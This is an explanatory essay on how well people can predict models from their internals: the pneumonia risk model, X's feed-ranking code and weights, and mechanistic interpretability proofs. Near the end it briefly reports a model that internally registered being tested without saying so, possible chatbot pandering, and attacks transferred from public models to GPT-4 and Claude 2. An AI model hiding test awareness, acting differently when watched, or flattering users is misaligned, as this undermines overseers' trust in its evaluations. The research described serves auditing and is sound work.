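In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. The 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The researchers believe that the neural network had learned both patterns. If so, they were right to worry about mistakes they had not found, but reading every rule would not have revealed these, because a readable model shows only the patterns it has learned itself.

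The heart-rate curve hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero for heart rate. The 1997 study had noted this coding in a footnote to a table, but it was the odd curve that drew attention to it.

The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, then dips above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump reflects retirement, which may change people's activity and health insurance. The second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact. They attribute the dip to having very few patients of that age. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. These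 explanations are plausible, but the 2015 paper doesn't test them.

### What the reader has to know already

Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on how people use the model. In his 2022 slides, Caruana calls the unedited model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. The model needs repair only before someone uses it to decide on that care. No accuracy score on these data could have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care. Deleting the term would probably make the score slightly worse.

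Nothing in the model's internals marks the term as faulty either, so the reader had to find the curve surprising and know how hospitals treat asthmatics. But treatment can also distort a curve without making it look odd. Suppose good hospital care halves the extra risk from heart failure. The model would still show heart failure raising the risk, as a doctor expects, so she would probably not question it, even though the curve understates the danger to a patient sent home.

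Redrawing the asthma term also requires knowing asthmatics' risk without the care they usually receive, which nobody knows. Caruana (2017) points out that collecting this data would be unethical because it would mean withholding that care. He adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. If they arrive less ill, part of their lower risk may be real and would persist at home, in which case a large positive score for asthma would overcorrect.

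Correlated features make editing even harder. One of the model's inputs is the number of diseases a patient has, and the 1997 study's list of variables shows that asthma is one of the ten conditions counted. To find out what the model would predict for the same woman without asthma, a doctor has to change both the asthma input and the count. If the doctor deletes only the asthma term, asthma still affects the score through the count.

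Retraining without the asthma feature could move the problem to other features, where it is harder to notice. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of other features correlated with them. Suppose that 60 of every 100 wheezing patients have asthma, that patients with asthma score 0.40 lower, and that wheezing by itself makes no difference. A model without the asthma feature could partly reproduce the pattern by giving wheezing a score of roughly −0.24. It would then underestimate the risk for the 40 wheezing patients without asthma, who never benefited from the special treatment. Deleting the asthma term from the finished model avoids this, although other curves may already include some of the effect.

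Reading every curve also becomes impractical as models grow. The same paper describes a GA2M for hospital readmissions that has more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as boosted trees (0.783 against 0.784), but the paper could show only the six largest terms for each of three patients. Those terms may explain an individual prediction without revealing a bad term elsewhere in the model. Pairwise terms can be hard to read even in a small model. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular methods produce heat maps too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a simple bump-like shape and was nearly as accurate as GA2Ms on six benchmarks.

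### Does readability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions on matters like bail and medical treatment should rest on models people can read, and that adding explanations to a black box is a poor substitute. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so one that is needed alongside the black box must sometimes be wrong. Someone looking for a fault then has to troubleshoot both the black box and its explanation.

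Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

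She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting them helped much more. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model led to a similar discovery, though Caruana and colleagues report no gain in accuracy from it.

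Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. She concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, that companies would find them harder to profit from, and that too broad a ban could discourage useful work.

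The 2005 pneumonia study predates her argument but contains one for the other side, that even small gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal. Cooper and colleagues estimated that each percentage point cut from emergency-room pneumonia admissions would save the United States $89 million a year. Doctors had sent home 280 of the 686 test patients, while the neural network recommended home treatment for 394. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. But 132 of the network's 394 had been in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done just as well at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics, so the estimate can't show that the network was safe to use. Cooper and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

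How far Rudin's claim holds also depends on the kind of data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes neural networks as generally the best performers when data are plentiful. On tabular data, additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly when the dataset is small, and boosted trees generally outperform neural networks. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can make those models readable in some ways without losing accuracy.

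Recent comparisons mostly support her view for tabular data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested a new GA2M on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They also describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven additive models were competitive with five black-box models on 20 datasets. Among readable methods, Billa and colleagues found that boosted additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, did best at predicting numbers. They found no method that was consistently best at classification, which is the pneumonia model's task.

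Although GA2Ms rank well, a model that people can check might rank lower. The new model fits terms for every pair of features, each at several levels of detail. With the pneumonia data's 46 features, that would mean 1,035 pairs, compared with the 10 that Caruana and colleagues kept. Training pushes unneeded terms toward zero, but a doctor might still have far more to inspect.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested models out of distribution by removing whole regions of the input space from the training data of 40 datasets and testing the models on the missing regions. Their GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method (p = 0.006). In these tests, the relationship between inputs and outcomes stayed the same and only the inputs were unfamiliar. Sending asthmatics home would change that relationship, because more of them would die without intensive care, even though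 they would look just like the patients in the training data.

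## X's published recommendation code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code that chooses the posts in its main feed, For You. Elon Musk, who owned the company and later renamed it X, wrote that anyone interested could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In effect, he promised that readers of the code could do forward simulation on other people's feeds. Readers could see the whole of the apartment formula and the pneumonia model, but X has released its code in parts, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so what a reader could predict has depended on which parts were public.

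### How the system builds a feed

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, describe four stages in the 2025 version. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts she follows, and the system finds the others with models of her interests. A ranking model then estimates the probability that she will like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

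score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that the system has labelled unsafe. The last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts to follow.

The formula has the same form as the apartment formula, with the weights as its coefficients. But unlike the number of bathrooms, which anyone can count, each probability p is the output of a neural network. A user deciding whether to add a photograph to her post could use the weights to see how much each change in probability counts, but she would need the network to find out how much the photograph changes the probabilities.

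### What a reply was worth in 2023

The 2023 code did not include the weights. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter had to publish them separately because it adjusted them often and stored them elsewhere. He considered the weights the most important part of the release because no major platform had published such a formula before.

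Accounts still disagree about how heavily the code weights replies. Messing (2023) reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and Engadget repeated the figure in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Bekavac and Mayer say a reply was worth 27 likes.

Twitter replaced the weights file soon after the release. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply the post's author engages with, and −369 for a report. A reply was then worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. Messing wrote within days of the release, so the first file probably gave replies a weight of 27, which Twitter then halved. He may instead have confused likes with retweets, although his other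 two figures (half a retweet for a like, 75 for a reply the author engages with) match the new file.

Other early readings were wrong because people were looking at real code but did not know which part of the system it ran. Social Media Today (2023) repeated a claim that likes boosted a post 30 times and retweets 20 times. Messing pointed out that people who claimed to have found ranking parameters in the code had been looking at numbers used to retrieve posts. He also checked a rumour that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, and found that the code in question belonged to Spaces, its live audio product.

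### Reading 615,000 lines backwards

Bekavac and Mayer read the code more systematically. The repository they audited, which X last updated in September 2025, has about 615,000 lines. They worked back from the finished timeline to the sources of each decision. For each component, they checked that the pipeline serving the feed could reach it. They then traced each signal the component used until they found where it was produced or the trail left the published code. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help locate definitions and trace references, and verified the results themselves.

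They sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What a reader can see | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully inspectable | The rule and all its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| Interface only | A call to an outside service or model, and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post |
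| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can become candidates by extra routes |

The reputation formula is round(130 + 5.21 × ln r), where r is the account's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the network of who follows whom. Since 5.21 × ln 10 is about 12, an account with ten times the PageRank gets 12 more points, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. A reader can calculate this difference exactly but can't use it to predict a feed, because in the 2025 pipeline the reputation score is only an input to the ranking model, and the published code doesn't show how the model uses it.

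Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something X did not publish. Two are the ranking models. Another is the set of 30 ranking weights, which all have a placeholder value of zero in the code. X also left out the settings that switch whole components on or off, the instructions it gives Grok, and the definitions of Grok's labels. A reader can see that a post labelled "spam" may disappear, but not what makes Grok call a post spam or how often Grok is wrong.

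The repository also contains code that no longer does anything. X rebuilt the feed in 2025 around a single pipeline but left three older ones in place, and their files refer to 36 parameters that X no longer defines anywhere. One of these used to let verified authors reach strangers without a like or follow from someone in the stranger's network. It was on by default in July 2023, when anyone could get verified by paying for a blue checkmark. Someone who found it in the 2025 repository could easily conclude that subscribers still had this advantage. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have reported such findings themselves if they had not checked which code the feed could reach.

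Their audit identifies what a reader would need to predict the feed. It doesn't measure how well anyone can predict it, because they didn't ask people to guess what a user would see and score the guesses. People who have used X may well guess better than the missing parts suggest.

### Following one reply

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the tiers by tracing how the system scores a reply for someone who does not follow its author, a subscriber with a blue checkmark.

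The reply first has to be retrieved as a candidate by a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from strangers. Unpublished settings determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies, so a reader of the code can't tell whether this reply will be retrieved.

X's published recommendation code drops any reply more than 48 hours old, along with duplicates and posts the viewer has already seen. Because these rules are written into the code, a reader can be confident that a three-day-old reply will not pass through this pipeline.

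The system then fetches the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. It sends this information to Navi, an external ranking model that returns 15 probabilities. The reader can't calculate the result from this point on, because she has neither the model nor the weights for its outputs.

After that, she can follow the arithmetic again. The code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the original score. X may have changed either factor in the running system. Even if it hasn't, she does not know the original score or the scores of the competing posts. Four filters can then remove the reply if Grok has labelled it gory, pornographic, violent or spam. If it is not removed, the mixing stage places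 it among advertisements and other modules, some at fixed positions.

Predicting how the model responds to changed inputs has become harder in at least one respect. In the March 2023 code, a checkmark doubled an author's score with people who did not follow him and quadrupled it with people who did, so a reader of the code could tell how losing it would change the score. By 2025, X had removed those multipliers and made checkmark status an input to the ranking model, so a reader can no longer tell whether losing the checkmark would lower the score or raise it. Even in 2023, Narayanan warned against treating a doubled score as doubled reach, because reach depends on the post, the viewer and how users respond.

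### What code can supply

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

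X's code mainly offers structural transparency, and only for the parts that people wrote by hand. A patient reader can see how the age filter works or why a stranger's reply loses almost half its score. The code offers functional transparency only in outline, because readers can see that the system adds up weighted probabilities but not the rules the network uses to arrive at them. Twitter's 2023 release included code for training its ranking models, but predicting a feed requires knowing what the models learned, and it is unclear whether anyone could work that out even from a complete set of parameters.

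Each feed also depends on the viewer's history, the settings at the time, and any experiment X has placed the viewer in. The system uses Grok to label each post once and stores the result. Bekavac and Mayer note that an auditor who later ran Grok on the same post might get a different label. To explain why a post vanished from a feed, the auditor would need the stored label as well as the model.

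Whether the code is enough depends on what the person wants to know. An engineer looking for a bug in the age filter may need only the code, but a user who wants to know why she saw a particular post needs a record of the run that selected it.

### Ranking with a Grok-based model

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not audit this system. X (2026) states in the repository's README that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics. The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in modern language models, and X built it from the published code of Grok-1. Phoenix predicts 15 actions a viewer might take, from liking a post to reporting it, based on the posts the viewer has liked, replied to and shared.

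The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, as both Messing and Narayanan explain, although one researcher told Engadget that the old system counted actual likes and shares and that the new one predicts them. The more important change is that the network now learns patterns directly from the viewer's history. Engineers used to give the ranking model features they had designed, such as the reputation score, and a reader could at least see what those were. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the change moves decisions beyond what X's own engineers, as well as the public, can understand.

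The new design is easier to reason about in one way, because Phoenix scores each candidate post separately. A post's predicted probabilities therefore do not depend on which other posts are in the same batch. Its place in the feed still depends on the other posts, because the system sorts posts by score and lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly.

X withheld the weights from the January release "for security reasons", according to Engadget. PPC Land (2026) found that the release also lacked the trained model, the training data and the advertising code, although Musk had promised ten days earlier to publish all the code for recommending ordinary posts and advertisements. X's documentation described the published model as representative of the internal one except for some changes for scale.

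In May, X added code for placing advertisements, classifiers for things like spam, and a small, trained two-layer version of Phoenix. Anyone could now run retrieval and ranking from start to finish, but the small model's predictions might not match those of the model that ranks real feeds. The README for that release still gave the scoring formula without the weights' values.

X published the weights on 13 August, along with code for the filters that decide whether a post can appear at all (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of that release, counts about sixty predictions in the new formula. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234.

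Dividing 234 by 0.5 led many users to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. This is wrong, because the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will take an action and not the number of people who have already taken it. Here is how the sum might look for one viewer and one post, with made-up probabilities and only four of the terms:

| Action | Probability | Weight | Contribution to the score |
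| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 10% | 0.5 | +0.0500 |
| Reply | 1% | 5 | +0.0500 |
| Copy the link | 0.1% | 20 | +0.0200 |
| Report | 0.001% | −234 | −0.0023 |

The report term subtracts about a twentieth as much from the post's score as the like term adds. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. X has since added a long comment to the code explaining the mistake.

The August code allows some definite predictions. A user who refreshes within three minutes may see much the same posts, because the system can reuse the scores it just calculated. If two posts by the same author are ranked, the second keeps 62.5% of its score. A post from someone the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score. These figures are the settings in the published file, and X can change them.

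The weights have changed since then. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for marking a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. The weight of a like rose to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to 79.

Mick also found a new rule that removes a post's points for predicted replies if Grok's spam check labels the post as fishing for replies. One of the rule's switches is missing from the public code. Mick thinks it is probably on, since X would otherwise have little reason to look up the labels. That may be a good guess, but the rule belongs in Bekavac and Mayer's parameter-dependent tier, because readers can tell what the rule would do but not whether it is active.

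### Reasoning about a feed's mistakes

An error is harder to define for a feed than for a house-price estimate. The system can make a wrong prediction, such as a reply that never comes. It can also predict a reply correctly and still serve the viewer badly, if she replies because the post made her angry.

The published weights gave readers a reason to suspect this second kind of failure. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* argues from the 2023 values that a formula that weights replies so heavily will favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. The weights alone can't establish this, because the result also depends on which posts people reply to.

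A later study of users' feeds found supporting evidence. As described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), 715 American users installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds in September and October 2024. The algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with the values users said they held. Replies were only 6.8% of users' interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence. The study was observational, so it can't isolate the effect of the reply weight.

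Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest source of such "ragebait". He said that X had recently given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other. If this is the change Bier meant, it multiplies the weight by four rather than 15. Readers can't tell from the code how the change affected the amount of ragebait.

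A reader can also work out where the spam filters will make more mistakes. Some of X's classifiers are set to catch more spam, which means they also flag more legitimate posts. X applies 26 extra checks when the viewer does not follow the author. Wrongly hidden posts should therefore be more common among recommendations from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and the same post may reach an author's followers but be hidden from everyone else. The code gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell how common these mistakes are.

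### The case for partial publication

Even the incomplete releases were useful. In 2023, readers learned how much subscribers' scores went up, and that Twitter kept separate statistics on posts by Musk and by lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Messing thought these statistics showed how closely the company watched the effect of new features on Musk's own account. Narayanan noted that, because the negative weights were large, users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking posts they didn't want.

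Readers can sometimes use the code to rule things out too. In the 2025 release, Grok labels posts as left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking input or score adjustment in the published code that uses the label. If X switches on the logging, the code can count how many posts of each kind it serves to a user, but they could not determine what X does with the counts. They list gaps like this as requests researchers could make under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some of a platform's non-public data.

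Twitter said it held code back in 2023 to protect users' safety and privacy and its own defences against bad actors, including people who exploit children. The privacy argument is strongest for the trained models and their data, and Narayanan accepted it. He was less convinced that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and make their algorithms more resistant to it. But Messing found details in the released code that could help scammers avoid detection. X called the weights a security matter in January 2026 and published them in August, so it evidently came to consider the risk acceptable.

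Readers also cannot verify that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would make the hand-written rules much more useful for prediction, but it would not make Phoenix easier to interpret.

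PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* describes a new tool, introduced with the August release, that can show users whether X's systems have limited the visibility of their account or posts. Users could not learn this about their own case by reading the code. The tool is therefore closer than the published code to the individual explanations that European law requires for some automated decisions.

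## A small neural network reverse-engineered from its weights

X withheld the trained weights of the full model that ranks its feed. By contrast, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network they studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, so they had its code, its training data and all of its roughly 226,000 parameters. They tried to work out from the parameters how the network did its task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

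The network is a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and a clock starts again after 12. Modulo 113, the count returns to 0 at 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy eventually reached nearly 100%.

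### Numbers as angles

The network adds numbers by rotation, as you can on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30°, so nine is at 270° and five is at 150°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add two angles together. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

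sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, the cosines are 0 and −0.866 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.866, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 60°. Two o'clock scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours score 0.866, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

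With 113 numbers around one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and the right answer would score 1 while its neighbours scored 0.998. The trained network gets a wider margin by adding up the scores from five circles with different spacing. On circle k, the number n sits at an angle of n × k × 360° / 113, and the five circles have k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This table shows three of the possible answers to 50 + 80, with the circles weighted equally, although the network's own weights differ somewhat.

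| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Circle 14 barely separates 17 from 25, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. Circle 35 puts the same two numbers nearly opposite each other, so the total is still much higher for 17.

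### Testing the account

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Formulas in sines and cosines replace 433 of the 512 neurons | 0.00000025 |
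| The five-circle formula replaces the scores | 0.00000005 |
| Everything in the scores except the five circles removed | 0.00000007 |
| The signals that carry the five circles removed | 5.27 |

Without its five circles, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing everything except the circles made it slightly better. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the circles to compute its answers.

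The researchers found broadly the same mechanism in networks of other sizes and with other prime numbers in place of 113. But training can also produce other mechanisms, so someone who has understood one network still has to check whether another works the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that later researchers found networks that added by a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and others that ran several methods in parallel.

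### What the account lets a user predict

A person who knows about the circles can predict the network's answer to any sum, and can predict that raising one input by 1 raises the answer by 1. But she could predict the same things from the network's test accuracy, without looking inside. Knowing about the circles is more useful for predicting what will happen if someone alters the network, for example by removing one of the circles.

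During training, the network first memorized its training examples and got most others wrong. Its test accuracy rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at each stage using only its five circles. That score began to improve between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary test results stayed flat, so a general method was forming while the outputs still looked like pure memorization. But the researchers chose the five circles by studying the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

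The account is little help with any errors left in the finished network. The quickest way to find them is to run the network on all 12,769 sums.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network could replace running it on every input. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

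A transformer's attention step sets how much each item in a list contributes to the output. These networks give larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, then copy whatever they attend to.

Reading the weights gives some idea of where the model makes errors. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists. The average error rate is 0.08%, so most errors must have another cause. Lists with several numbers just below the largest are a likely source. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, for example, the 40 gets only 53% of the attention.

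Gross and colleagues wrote computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. They compared 102 proof strategies. A proof is short, or compact, if a computer needs few operations to carry it out, and its bound is tight if that value is close to the true accuracy. The figures here are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
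| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem about networks of this type that lets the computer check far fewer cases. For example, the network is right on the list 12, 40, 7, 25 if it is right on every list with 40 as its largest number, 25 in last place and only 12s or only 7s as the other numbers. The strategy also uses the worst case for the order of the numbers, which makes little difference because order hardly affects these networks.

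The proofs that require the least computation skip some combinations of numbers and assume the worst case for the parts left uncalculated. The method in the table's last two rows limits how much this assumption weakens the guarantee by separating a component's average effect from its variation. It works because the researchers knew which components hardly vary.

These proofs also narrow down where the model errs, because any error must be among the lists that a proof fails to certify. The second strategy leaves about 790,000 lists uncertified. Only about one in sixty of these is a real error, and identifying which ones requires the brute-force proof.

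### How small residues add up

The short proofs lose so much accuracy because the explanation of the mechanism is slightly incomplete. In the calculation that sets the attention, the preference for larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, and ignoring everything else in the finished calculation causes only a small error.

But the finished calculation is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out in full is one of the computations that a short proof tries to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore tried simplifying each matrix separately, which introduced a small error each time. Since they didn't know how these errors would combine, they had to assume the worst case, and the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

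In a simpler case, if a hundred components each contribute an error of 1 in a random direction, the total error is typically about 10. Someone who can't rule out that all the errors point the same way has to allow for a total of 100.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, understandable explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about the typical case. They also found that the bounds were tighter when the simplified account fitted the network more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. A proof can therefore test how faithful an explanation is.

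### Running a model and predicting it

To predict a model's behavior without running it, a user needs a description that covers many inputs and is simple enough to use. Having the parameters doesn't guarantee that such a description exists.

Suppose networks of some size can compute 2ⁿ different functions. Most of these functions have no exact description much shorter than n bits, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, which is enough for fewer than one in a thousand of the functions.

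A particular trained network may well have a short description, because training doesn't choose functions at random. "Add the two numbers modulo 113" describes nearly everything that Nanda and colleagues' network does. They knew that description from the start because they had chosen the task, but working out how the network carried it out still took considerable manual work. For a model that answers questions or ranks posts, nobody has a correct rule to start from.

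The classic undecidability results do not apply to a neural network with a fixed number of layers, a limited input length and numbers of finite precision. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Both results depend on programs that can run without limit, whereas such a network always stops and has finitely many inputs. A computer could therefore in principle answer any precise question about the network's outputs by trying every input, as the brute-force proof did with 16.8 million lists.

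Most models have too many possible inputs to test them all. Shortcuts exist for some networks, but no known shortcut is fast for all of them. For common types of network, even deciding whether any input in a given range can push an output past a threshold is NP-complete. A method that always did this quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

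Undecidability can become relevant again if a network runs in a loop with unlimited memory, for example as an agent that can write and reread any number of notes. Even then, the theorems rule out only a procedure that works for every such system, so a particular one may still be predictable.

### What auditors gain from access

People who can't predict a model's behavior from its parameters may still be able to use the parameters to find its errors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries will miss important failures. Without further assumptions, queries can't guarantee anything about a system unless they cover every possible input. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and developers who know the tests can fix the outputs on those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

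Much of the benefit of access to a model's internals comes from gradients, which show how the output would change if any part of the input or internal activity changed slightly. A program can follow the gradient toward an input that makes the model fail. Without the internals, it has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or find an input that makes a public model fail and try it on the private one, where it may not work. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on public models in this way. These attacks show how useful gradients are, but also that an auditor can sometimes find failures without access to the target model itself.

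This kind of attack requires no understanding of the model. It gives the auditor an input on which the model fails, but she still has to work out which other inputs would cause the same failure.

Examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that it doesn't have a particular failure, which queries rarely do. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The only evidence against pandering she can get from queries is conversations in which the chatbot doesn't seem to pander. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had identified as liberal or conservative. In practice, though, she would know only that the classifiers she tried could not tell.

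Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data and documentation. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group supplied the training data, for instance, can guess which biases to test for. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers could expect trouble from data collected only in hospitals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum access an audit needs, because their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves, and points out that stronger access brings more risk. The two papers are compatible, since an auditor with access to the internals can also run queries. Casper and colleagues propose ways to reduce the risk of leaks, such as an interface that lets auditors run their tools on a model without copying its parameters, or supervised work at the company's offices.

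In a preliminary experiment at Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) found an error by querying Claude 3.5 Haiku, but had to examine the model's internals to find the cause. They gave the model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Inside the model, they found that signals for harm and for refusal combined to draw attention away from the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal signal raised accuracy to 93%.

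A model's internals can also reveal things its outputs leave out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. A model that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere, so these cases matter for predicting errors. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

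### Larger models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took much manual effort and that larger models use more mechanisms, and bigger ones, for harder tasks. Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. One of them, at Google DeepMind, includes Nanda and announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems.

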